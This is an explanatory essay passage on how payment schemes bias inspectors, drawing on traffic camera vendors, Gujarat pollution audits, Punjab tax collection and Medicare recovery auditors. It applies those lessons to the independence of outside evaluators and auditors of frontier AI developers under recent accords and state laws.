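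The low payment rate helps explain why Phoenix might want to pay this way. A driver who ignores the mailed ticket does not have to pay unless someone delivers it in person by a deadline. Verra is responsible for that delivery, and its process servers must make at least three attempts, ask the neighbours and search public databases before they give up. Under a flat fee, Verra would save money by doing only what the contract required, whereas the $20 rewards it for finding the driver.

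It also rewards Verra for issuing more tickets, whether or not they are correct. Phoenix limited this risk in one respect by identifying the roads for its nine longer-term cameras itself, based on their history of speed-related crashes. The other eight cameras rotate among school zones.

Supervision looks weaker. When the *Arizona Republic* asked which cameras had produced the most tickets, neither the police nor the street department could provide the figures. The police said they did not store such data, which comes from Verra, and called their department an "intermediary" that passes files to a state agency. Without figures for each camera, a city would struggle to notice one that produced unusually many tickets. Checking for such cameras might have revealed the errors in Baltimore sooner.

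The earlier programme relied more heavily on ticket fees. Phoenix paid its vendor $31.85 for each citation that went through the courts, according to Thornton's *Amid spike in red light fatalities*. In its last financial year, 2018–19, the programme took in about $1.3 million, and the city had about $57,000 left after paying the vendor and its own staff. Over five years, the city kept an average of $28,000 a year. The City of Phoenix says the new programme is not meant to raise revenue and that any surplus will go to road safety.

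Arizona's voters may end the arrangement. According to ABC15's *Arizona voters will decide the future of photo enforcement cameras* (2026), 61 per cent of them approved Proposition 319 on 3 November 2026. The measure bans speed and red-light cameras except where a city or state agency has a signed contract by the end of 2026. A city with a contract must ask its own voters for permission at the next general election and every ten years after that. If they refuse, the city has 90 days to switch the cameras off.

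The Arizona Senate's *Senate Concurrent Resolution 1004* (2026) lists protecting citizens from the abuses of outsourcing law enforcement to "private, for-profit entities" among its aims, but it has no rule on how a city may pay such a company. A city that wins its local vote could keep paying $20 a ticket for another decade.

### Cities want the money too

Bans on per-ticket pay do not change the city's share of the fines. West Hollywood collected more than $8.8 million from its red-light cameras, according to TheNewspaper.com's *California Appeals Court Defends Red Light Cameras*. Of a typical $336 California fine in 2008, the courts received $130 and the state $68, so other parts of government also had a financial interest in the fines.

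Two studies of ordinary police tickets suggest that such interests affect enforcement even when no vendor is involved. Garrett and Wagner (2009), in *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror*, followed counties in North Carolina from 1990 to 2003. The counties issued significantly more tickets in the year after their revenue fell, but did not issue fewer after it rose. If tickets depended only on how people drove, the fall in revenue should have made no difference. The pattern does not prove that anyone ordered more tickets, because a county short of money might also change its policing in other ways.

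*Political Economy at Any Speed* (Makowsky and Stratmann, 2009) examined individual traffic stops in Massachusetts, where officers could choose between a warning and a fine. Officers were more likely to fine drivers from out of town, who cannot vote in local elections and have further to travel to contest a ticket. The difference was larger in towns whose voters had refused to raise property taxes above a state limit. This is stronger evidence of a fiscal motive because the study compared drivers stopped for similar speeds.

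A camera records violations regardless of where the driver lives, so it cannot favour locals in the same way. But a city can decide where to put the camera, how long the yellow light lasts and how much leeway to give drivers. These studies make it more plausible that money influenced such decisions in places like Chicago and Florida, where the vendor's contract did not reward extra tickets, but they do not show how often it did.

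### What cameras do to crashes

Revenue would matter less if the cameras reliably prevented crashes. The largest body of evidence is in *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* (2020), a review of 38 studies by Cohn, Kakar, Perkins and colleagues. Cameras were associated with a 24 per cent fall in right-angle crashes, in which one car hits the side of another, and a 20 per cent fall in crashes that caused injuries. They were also associated with a 19 per cent rise in rear-end crashes, presumably because more drivers braked suddenly.

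Many studies of this kind overestimate how much cameras reduce crashes because they don't account for how cities choose the sites. Cities tend to install cameras after an intersection has had an unusually bad few years, and crashes there would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

Houston's case avoids the problem because voters ended the whole programme in a referendum in November 2010, so no intersection lost its cameras because of its recent crashes. Gallagher and Fisher (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks*, studied the shutdown using twelve years of police crash records. Right-angle crashes rose by 26 per cent once the cameras were off, and all other crashes fell by 18 per cent. They found no evidence that the cameras had reduced the total number of crashes or injuries.

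In both works, cameras replace some right-angle crashes with other kinds, but the works differ on whether fewer people get hurt. The Houston result comes from one city and might not hold where engineers chose better sites or longer yellow lights. The early figures from Los Angeles are too small to resolve this. After nine months, crashes had risen slightly at three of the first four camera intersections, but by less than the citywide increase of 11 per cent.

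If cameras prevent right-angle crashes but cause rear-end ones, they do the most good at intersections where right-angle crashes are common and rear-end ones are rare.

### The comparison nobody offered in court

None of these four studies compares cities that pay per ticket with cities that pay a flat fee. The drivers who sued ACS had no such comparison either, which is partly why McConnell ruled against them in 2008. Claims about how the pay formula affects the number of tickets, or the share that are wrong, therefore rest on the theory and on individual cases.

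California has some of the data for a better test. Vendors there must report each year the number of violations their cameras recorded, citations the police issued and citations the courts dismissed, along with crashes before and after installation. A researcher could compare cities whose contracts had cost-neutral clauses with cities that paid an unconditional flat fee. If the clauses made vendors less careful, the courts should have dismissed a larger share of tickets in the cost-neutral cities, especially at intersections where fines barely covered the fee.

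Cities that expected few violations had more reason to insist on cost neutrality, so a simple comparison between cities could show fewer tickets under cost-neutral contracts even though those contracts rewarded ticketing. Following the same intersections through a change of contract would be more informative, provided that the city did not also change the yellow lights, the grace period or the cameras.

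## Experiments and records from other paid inspectors

The best evidence on how pay changes an inspector's reports comes from outside traffic enforcement. In India and Pakistan, economists worked with governments to randomly assign inspectors to a new pay scheme or the old one. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays the auditors who check its payments a share of the money they recover and publishes how often they lose on appeal, but it has run no such experiment on them.

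### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of them choose and pay a private audit firm themselves, which is called a client-pays model. The auditor is supposed to visit in three seasons of the year, measure air and water pollution, and send the results to the factory and the state regulator.

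Many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements, despite rules that looked strict, because factories paid too little for a proper audit. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

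Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233, chosen at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
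- Engineering colleges back-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the back-check readings were over the limit. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the permitted level, compared with only 19 per cent of the back-check readings.

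The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the back-checks found, though an auditor trying to please a client would have no reason to hide a very low reading. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a passing figure was cheaper than taking a proper sample, so the old system seems to have produced careless audits as well as biased ones.

Across all pollutants, the back-checks found 56 per cent of readings within the limits, while the auditors reported about 85 per cent. The difference of 29 percentage points measures the auditors' false negatives. Under the new system, it shrank by 23 points, or about 80 per cent.

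Part of the original 29 points may have an innocent explanation. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls for the auditor and turn them off before the back-checkers arrived. But auditors under the new system also arranged their visits in advance, so this cannot easily explain the improvement.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing result at plants in the new one, so the new system did not simply attract more honest firms. The evidence is weaker when the comparison is limited to these firms and also uses the back-checks to adjust for real differences in pollution. The firms still reported more of the pollution under the new system, but the difference could be due to chance.

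Another difficulty is that roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest plants had the most reason not to file. When Duflo and colleagues gave more weight to plants that resembled the missing ones, the estimated improvement fell from 23 points to 19.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the estimate. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although other samples from the same plants suggest that those high readings were genuine.

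The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities more than 70 per cent of the time when pollution was over ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit. More accurate audits apparently changed behaviour only where a bad result was likely to have serious consequences.

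In a parallel experiment, the regulator's own inspections roughly doubled, from two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the extra inspections led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. This result was preliminary. The estimated fall was about half as large as the one from better audits, so the extra inspections may have had some effect that the study was too small to detect.

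### What the accuracy bonus added

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes caused the results, because every plant in the new system received all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected some to fail alone. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still not take the measurements. With back-checks but no assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win customers. An assigned auditor might do poor work if the fee did not cover the cost of a proper audit.

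The accuracy bonus started in the second year, which allows a partial test of its effect. At plants in the new system, the pollution that auditors reported had been falling during the first year, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. There was no similar jump at the other plants. The plants are unlikely to have suddenly become dirtier, so the auditors were probably reporting more of the actual pollution.

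This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random. The number of audit firms working in the new system also rose from 18 to 27 between the two years, and the researchers had shown auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings. Either change could have made the reports more accurate without any bonus.

The formula also had a weakness, because it averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks across pollutants. An auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could still score well.

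Duflo and colleagues also report what they call tentative evidence that back-checks work without a bonus. Late in the second year, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked became more accurate at plants in the old system, probably because they realised that a back-check could happen there too.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, though the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to collude with the back-checkers. Random assignment every year would also be wasteful where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client, as in financial auditing. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, which matters for proposals to copy the design for AI.

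### Credit ratings and valuable clients

Credit-rating agencies face the same conflict when the company that issues debt pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies as evidence of biased ratings. One of them, Strobl and Xia (2011), compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

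Different methods may lead two rating agencies to disagree, but methods alone should not make the disagreement grow with the amount of business at stake, unless the most valuable clients are also the hardest to rate.

Griffin and Tang (2011) avoided that problem by studying a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by a pool of loans or other debts. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The difference between the two teams' ratings also predicted later downgrades. The surveillance team may have had better information as well as more independence, so the study does not prove that money explains the whole difference in accuracy.

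Unlike the Gujarat experiment, neither study changed anyone's pay at random. But they do suggest that the Gujarat result is not limited to cheap audits in a poorly supervised market. In the earlier formula, F + bN, a more valuable client makes b more negative.

### Tax collectors in Punjab

The best experiment on pay that rises with findings comes from the Pakistani province of Punjab. Three-person teams assess property tax there, each covering a "circle" of 2,000 to 10,000 properties. The tax follows a formula, but the team records the facts the formula uses. The tax on a rented home is ten times the tax on one its owner lives in, so a collector who records a tenant as the owner can save the landlord a great deal of money and ask for a bribe in return.

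In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken worked with the provincial government to assign bonus schemes at random among 482 tax circles. Over two years, 218 of them received one of three schemes. The simplest paid each circle's team 20 to 40 per cent of revenue above a benchmark based on past collections. The second adjusted this bonus for taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments. In the third, senior officials ranked the teams on a wider set of criteria.

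By the end of the second year, revenue was about 10 per cent higher in the circles with bonuses than in those without. The simplest scheme raised revenue most, by about 14 per cent, but the differences in total revenue between the schemes could be due to chance.

Most taxpayers paid no more tax, but their bribes went up. Owners in the bonus circles gave estimates of the usual bribe for a property like theirs that were 594 rupees (about $6), or 32 per cent, higher than those of owners elsewhere. These estimates are imprecise, partly because few people in a pilot had been willing to say what they had paid themselves, so the survey asked about similar properties instead. But owners also said bribes had become more frequent.

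An invented example shows how a bonus can raise both bribes and revenue. A landlord owes $100 in tax, and hiding it costs the landlord and the collector $20 each in risk and worry. Hiding it leaves them $60 better off in total, and a bribe of $50 splits that gain equally. If the collector earns a $30 bonus for reporting the tax, the landlord has to make up for part of the lost bonus, and the bribe rises to $65.

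If hiding the tax instead costs the collector and the landlord $40 each, they still gain $20 between them when there is no bonus. With the bonus, they would lose $10 by hiding it, so the collector reports the property and the landlord pays the full $100.

The results in Punjab fit this pattern. Teams with bonuses added or revalued 83 more properties per circle than teams without them, an increase of 86 per cent. The owners of these properties paid much more tax and did not report the higher bribes. Most of the extra properties were new to the tax register, but more than half of these new entries dated from before 2011. The collectors had probably already known about these older properties, especially as they did not report working longer hours than colleagues without bonuses.

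A bonus for revenue could also have led collectors to overtax people, the equivalent of a false positive. Khan and colleagues found little sign of this. Surveyors they sent to measure properties independently found that the tax paid on the typical property was too low, while the tax paid on newly assessed and revalued properties was about right on average. In a sample of 22 circles, appeals came to at most 1.5 per cent of revenue and were no more common where teams earned bonuses.

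In Punjab, the second scheme rewarded accuracy, but assessments under it were, if anything, slightly less accurate than those made without a bonus. The bonus also depended on revenue and satisfaction, whereas in Gujarat it depended on accuracy alone.

The low rate of overtaxation may not carry over to traffic cameras. Punjab's collectors could raise revenue by reporting properties they already knew about, but a camera vendor that forwards every clear violation can issue more tickets only by forwarding doubtful images or finding busier sites.

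### Medicare's recovery auditors

Medicare's recovery auditors resemble camera vendors more closely. They are private companies that look for improper payments to hospitals, doctors and suppliers ("providers"). The Congressional Research Service (2009) reported an official projection of $10.4 billion in improper payments for 2008, or 3.6 per cent of the claims Medicare paid.

The law allows the government to pay the auditors only out of the money they recover. In 2017 their basic fees ranged from 9 to 12.5 per cent for most claims and from 14 to 17.5 per cent for medical equipment, according to ICD10monitor's *General Question for the Week of January 16, 2017* (2017). They also earn a fee for finding that Medicare has underpaid a provider.

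During Medicare's original trial programme, an auditor returned its fee if the provider won the first appeal but kept it if the provider won at a later stage. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) later changed this rule, and Part B Insider's *Recovery Audit Contractors* reported that an auditor must now return its fee if the provider wins at any level.

Snell reported in *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress* that the auditors corrected $3.75 billion in wrong payments in the 2013 financial year. Providers appealed 500,629 of the findings, or 30.7 per cent, and won on 151,645 claims.

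CMS put the share overturned at 18.1 per cent. JD Supra's *CMS Issues 2013 RAC Report to Congress* points out that this may be misleading, because the same claim could be counted at several levels of appeal. If each claim is counted once, providers won about 30 per cent of the claims they appealed, or roughly 9 per cent of all findings. Even these figures are approximate, because some decisions concerned findings from earlier years.

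More than 94 per cent of the overpayments came from hospital inpatient claims, and many of the main types of finding concerned short stays. CMS then barred the auditors from reviewing whether patients should have been classed as inpatients. According to JD Supra, this was the main reason the money returned to Medicare fell from $3.03 billion to $1.6 billion the next year. Much of the auditors' income had evidently come from one type of judgement about expensive claims. A percentage fee encourages auditors to focus on such claims, because they earn more from a finding on a large claim than on a small one.

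The programme was much smaller by the 2021 financial year, when it collected $346 million and paid the auditors $57 million. CMS's *Appendices* puts their accuracy at 94.6 to 99.6 per cent, depending on the region. But providers fully or partly won 38 per cent of the claims decided at the first level of appeal and 42 per cent of those decided at the second.

Providers choose which findings to appeal and presumably pick the weakest, which would explain why the appeal results seem to contradict the accuracy scores. The claims providers won at the first level were equal to 6.5 per cent of those on which the auditors collected money that year, only slightly above the 5.4 per cent error rate in the least accurate region.

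Errors look more serious when measured in dollars rather than claims. Losses at the first level of appeal came to $52.7 million, 15 per cent of the money collected. Providers were more likely either to appeal expensive findings or to win those appeals, so an accuracy score that counts every claim equally can understate the harm.

In 2021, providers answered 168,385 requests for medical records from the auditors, who found a wrong payment in 21 per cent of those cases. The other requests took up providers' time without correcting anything, and the auditors' fees gave them no reason to avoid such requests.

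As with camera tickets, having to return the fee is too small a penalty to deter wrong findings by itself. CMS's *Statement of Work (SOW)* (2025), the contract terms for three of the regions, therefore adds other safeguards. The auditor isn't paid until the first two levels of appeal are over or the provider has missed the deadline to appeal. An independent contractor also checks the auditor's decisions every month, and the fee rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point of accuracy above 95 per cent.

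This bonus is stronger than it looks because it applies to everything the auditor recovers. Suppose an auditor with a 15 per cent fee collects $100 million, of which $5 million comes from mistaken findings. If nobody appeals, it earns $15 million. If it drops those findings, it collects only $95 million, but its accuracy rises to 100 per cent and its fee to 16 per cent, so it earns $15.2 million. Even when no provider appeals, the auditor gains by being accurate if the extra review costs less than $200,000.

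An auditor that improves from 90 to 95 per cent earns nothing more from the bonus, although CMS expects at least 95. A second bonus rewards auditors whose findings survive more than 90 per cent of first-level appeals. That looks hard to earn, since only 57 per cent of first-level decisions in 2021 went fully against the provider. Performant, an auditor with an 8 per cent basic fee, could already earn a similar bonus, according to AAPC's *Medical Review Don't Be Surprised If RAC Review Is Around the Corner*.

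Medicare pays every recovery auditor a percentage fee, so its record cannot show how many errors the fee causes. Auditors paid a flat fee might make as many mistakes, or find far fewer wrong payments. The record does show that an inspector paid a share of what it finds can still be right most of the time, at least where the people it accuses have a workable way to appeal and more at stake than a ticketed driver.

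### How much support each remedy has

The inspectors in these studies tended to err in the direction that paid them. Auditors in Gujarat, who depended on the factories for work, missed violations. When collectors in Punjab earned a share of the revenue, they reported more, and most of the additions appear to have been correct. Medicare's auditors also earn a share, and some of their findings were wrong. A positive b can therefore produce more true findings, more false ones or both, depending on how many real violations remain unreported and how easily someone can challenge a wrong finding.

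There is little evidence that flat fees work on their own. Gujarat's auditors also charged by the audit under the old system, and the price did not depend on whether they found violations. But a factory could refuse to pay for an unfavorable report or hire a more lenient firm the next time. The new fee was also nearly twice the old price, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a fixed fee from that of a higher one.

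Random assignment is the most direct answer to the client-pays problem because it stops the factory from choosing a lenient auditor. None of these studies tested it alone, so the support for it comes from this reasoning and from the success of a package that included it.

Back-checks have the most evidence of a separate effect, although none of it comes from a randomized comparison. In Gujarat, reported pollution rose sharply when auditors' pay began to depend on back-checks, and audit firms that had recently been back-checked became more accurate elsewhere. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

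A back-check works best when a second inspector can repeat the first one's work. An engineering college can sample the same pipe ten days later, and a Medicare reviewer can reread the same medical file. Red-teaming an AI model depends much more on the tester's skill, so if a second tester finds nothing, that doesn't show that the first one searched well.

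## AI evaluators paid by the developer they evaluate

Before the experiment in Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors. AI developers that hire outside evaluators usually choose and pay them too, but developers still run most of the published tests themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders, and found that developers had run 68 per cent themselves.

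That leaves about 166, or roughly two per system card, for everyone else. The same outside evaluators appear across developers, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. The rest of the funding comes from philanthropists, governments and other companies. A small group of funders appears more often than chance would explain.

This concentration of funding makes evaluators easier to pressure, because one that loses a funder has few others to turn to. But it is not evidence of bias, since a young field would have few funders even if none of them interfered.

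The map depends on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it probably understates how many evaluators take developers' money. Developers also write the system cards, so the 519 tests would not include any commissioned outside test or internal test that a developer left out. The true internal share could therefore be higher or lower than 68 per cent. The percentage also gives a two-day repeat of a developer's own test the same weight as a month of original work.

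### Apollo Research's rules for charging developers

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, generally charges its clients the market price for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo wants AI evaluation to grow into something like the larger, established inspection industries, and thinks this requires fair pay for evaluators. Apollo presents the fee as an interim arrangement until other ways of paying look promising. METR, by contrast, does not take developers' money for its evaluations.

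Apollo has four rules on conflicts of interest. It turns down work if the pay depends on the result. Apart from the evaluation contract, it takes no grants or investments from an organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluation. Apollo also refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

Under the first rule, the fee itself does not depend on what the evaluator finds. In the formula F + bN, the part of b that a contract can specify is therefore zero. The rule on grants matters because a grant has no market price. If a developer paid $500,000 for an evaluation and gave the evaluator another $2 million as a grant, the evaluator would risk $2.5 million by displeasing the developer.

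A market price can also reduce what an evaluator loses when a client leaves. Suppose a contract pays $1 million and the work costs $900,000. An evaluator that can move its staff to other projects loses only $100,000 if the developer does not renew. If each serious finding cuts the chance of renewal by 10 percentage points, b is minus $10,000. If the evaluator had to keep paying its staff without other work for them, b would be minus $100,000.

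The recusal rule covers an employee who owns shares in a developer, for example, but it can't cover Apollo's own interest in keeping a client. Apollo also wrote these rules itself, and an outsider would struggle to check whether it follows them.

Apollo gives every new project its highest level of confidentiality, and anyone who wants to share the work more widely has to justify doing so. This policy is sensible for research that could help someone misuse a model. But when Apollo does not publish a finding, outsiders cannot tell whether it withheld the finding to protect the public or to protect its client.

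### How a flat fee can still produce a lenient result

A developer can influence an evaluation without paying for a particular answer. Several ways of doing this are documented, but most claims about how they affect the findings are predictions based on other industries.

A developer may decide whether an outside evaluation happens at all. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework promised outside evaluation only if the company itself decided that a release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25 per cent for its commitment to having outsiders repeat its tests.

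It is also documented that developers choose their evaluators. The claim that they will favour lenient ones is only a prediction, though the evidence from Gujarat and credit ratings makes it plausible.

An evaluation's scope and time depend on the contract. Brundage and colleagues report that developers negotiate a separate contract for each assessment that involves confidential information, and that the public rarely sees the terms. There is also documented evidence that developers influence timing and scope.

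A developer's control over the time and scope of testing can greatly affect the findings, even if everyone is honest. Suppose a model has one serious flaw, and an evaluator has a one-in-ten chance of finding it on each day of testing. The evaluator has an 88 per cent chance of finding the flaw in 20 days, but only a 41 per cent chance in five. A developer that allows five days instead of 20 therefore more than halves its risk of a bad report. A narrow scope has a similar effect if the flaw is in a part of the system that the evaluator is not allowed to test.

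According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have not been able to examine developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether internal safeguards work. Inspectors in other fields, such as nuclear power, commonly work on site. Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access, because an evaluator could leak trade secrets or the model itself, but the same limits could also help a developer hide a weakness.

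A developer that controls publication can also choose which reports the public sees. Suppose it hires three evaluators, each with an even chance of finding a serious flaw, and publishes only a report that lists none. If their results are independent, the developer has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting at least one such report. With a single evaluator and a duty to publish, the chance would be 50 per cent. Developers' influence over publication is documented, but selective publication of this kind is a prediction. It would be hard to detect, because public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

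Selection could also favour alarming results. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used "somewhat scary" findings about their models' capabilities to their advantage, by deciding which evaluators get access and which results to feature in system cards. A dangerous capability is also evidence of a powerful product. If Leicht is right, an evaluator that wants repeat business might exaggerate what a model can do while playing down failures of its safeguards, and a single value of b would not describe both kinds of finding.

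The hope of contract renewal may put pressure on AI evaluators. This is a prediction, but a reasonable worry because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. An evaluator with two equal clients loses half its income when one leaves, compared with a sixth for an evaluator with six. But able evaluators are also scarce. If the same few names recur across system cards, a developer that drops one may not easily find a replacement, which gives the evaluator some bargaining power.

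An evaluator might also sell the developer other services. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the hypothetical example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. A critical report would reflect badly on the firm's own work and could cost it the design business. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who may do this work, but her point holds regardless. Apollo's published rules bar grants and investments from clients but do not mention selling them advice.

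### The independence rules in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards against most of these problems. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. They would work under standard terms, so a developer could not shop around for a favourable auditor. People moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait out a cooling-off period.

Auditors could also choose their own measures and change the audit's scope if they found something new. The developer could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions. The public might get a shortened or redacted report, but the full version would go to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A manager who wanted to suppress a finding would therefore need the board to go along with it.

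They recommend that a non-profit "auditor of auditors" enforce such rules, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. They also want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on audit quality, which could work as back-checks.

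The proposal leaves open who should pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but they do not require such a model before audits begin. Some contributors work for Apollo Research and METR, so they know the practical difficulties and stand to benefit from more demand for audits.

A client can hide less from a deeper audit. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and recommend the first for all frontier developers and the second soon for the most advanced ones. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on information from the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, so even an auditor with no conflict of interest has to take a good deal on trust.

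Brundage and colleagues also recommend continuous monitoring alongside periodic reviews, because AI systems change so often that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. This could make auditors more dependent on their clients, since an auditor that monitors a developer all year has more income to lose than one that visits once. Standard terms could reduce this risk by fixing the contract's length in advance and limiting the developer's right to end it early.

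### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

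The signatories committed to four layers of control, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board oversees the process, receives the auditor's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

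The companies choose their own auditors and will presumably pay them, since the accord sets up no other source of money. The board committee is the main protection against pressure from managers, because the auditor can report to people who do not run the development teams. But the committee's members have a duty to the company, and an unfavorable report could hurt the company's business.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on several, including the end of the month for hiring auditors. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that describes the accord as nonbinding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

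- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal safety team, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to have held a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor hired that early may advise on the standards and later judge whether they are good enough, much like the firm in Desai's example. Four weeks is a short time for choosing an auditor, so companies may well turn to firms they already know.

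Desai mainly objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise with either a thorough audit or a superficial one. She would require minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of the assessors' work.

### Illinois, Connecticut and the FRONTIER Act

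Illinois has gone further by requiring audits. Under its SB 315, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's main section, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The law firm Morrison Foerster puts the first audits in 2028. Because the developer hires the auditor, it chooses which one to use and would ordinarily pay for the audit.

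The law does limit some other ways a developer can influence the audit. It sets the audit's subject and has requirements on access and publication, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A developer cannot skip a year because it sees no need for outside scrutiny, which OpenAI's framework allowed.

But the developer still writes part of the standard. SB 315 requires it to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties. An auditor checking compliance could find that a developer had fully followed a weak framework. A city that lets its camera vendor write the screening rules has a similar problem, because the vendor can follow its own rules and still send out bad tickets.

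Other governments are considering independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government licenses or approves to verify developers' safety practices. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs. The IVOs would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. An earlier House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also had a part on independent verification. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

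In spring 2026 Connecticut enacted a pilot programme under which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A developer with a certificate from one will find it easier to defend itself in court, but can still be liable. Under both the FRONTIER Act and the Connecticut pilot, developers would typically select and pay their IVO. AI Frontiers argues that this is a serious flaw, since the licence limits who can compete for the work but the developer still decides who gets it. Connecticut's limit of five might help a little by giving developers fewer chances to find a lenient verifier.

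Virginia has so far only ordered a study. A state commission is to recommend legislation for licensing IVOs, and the Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a bill in early 2027.

### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California's IVO bill, SB 813, passed, although AI Frontiers reports that it failed. The Senate accepted the Assembly's final changes 37–0 on 30 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text.

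The bill changed a great deal before it was signed, which may explain the mistake. Under an early version, if someone sued a certified developer over harm caused by its model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. AI Frontiers describes a liability shield of this sort, and that part of the bill did fail. Under the signed law, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

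Under SB 813, hiring an auditor is voluntary. The bill requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for IVOs, including criteria on pay, by 1 January 2028. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but it may not accept terms that make any payment, or its size, depend on the results. This is close to Apollo's policy, except that a state agency would apply it. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an IVO whose conflicts of interest impair its independence, and each IVO must report relevant changes in its funding every year.

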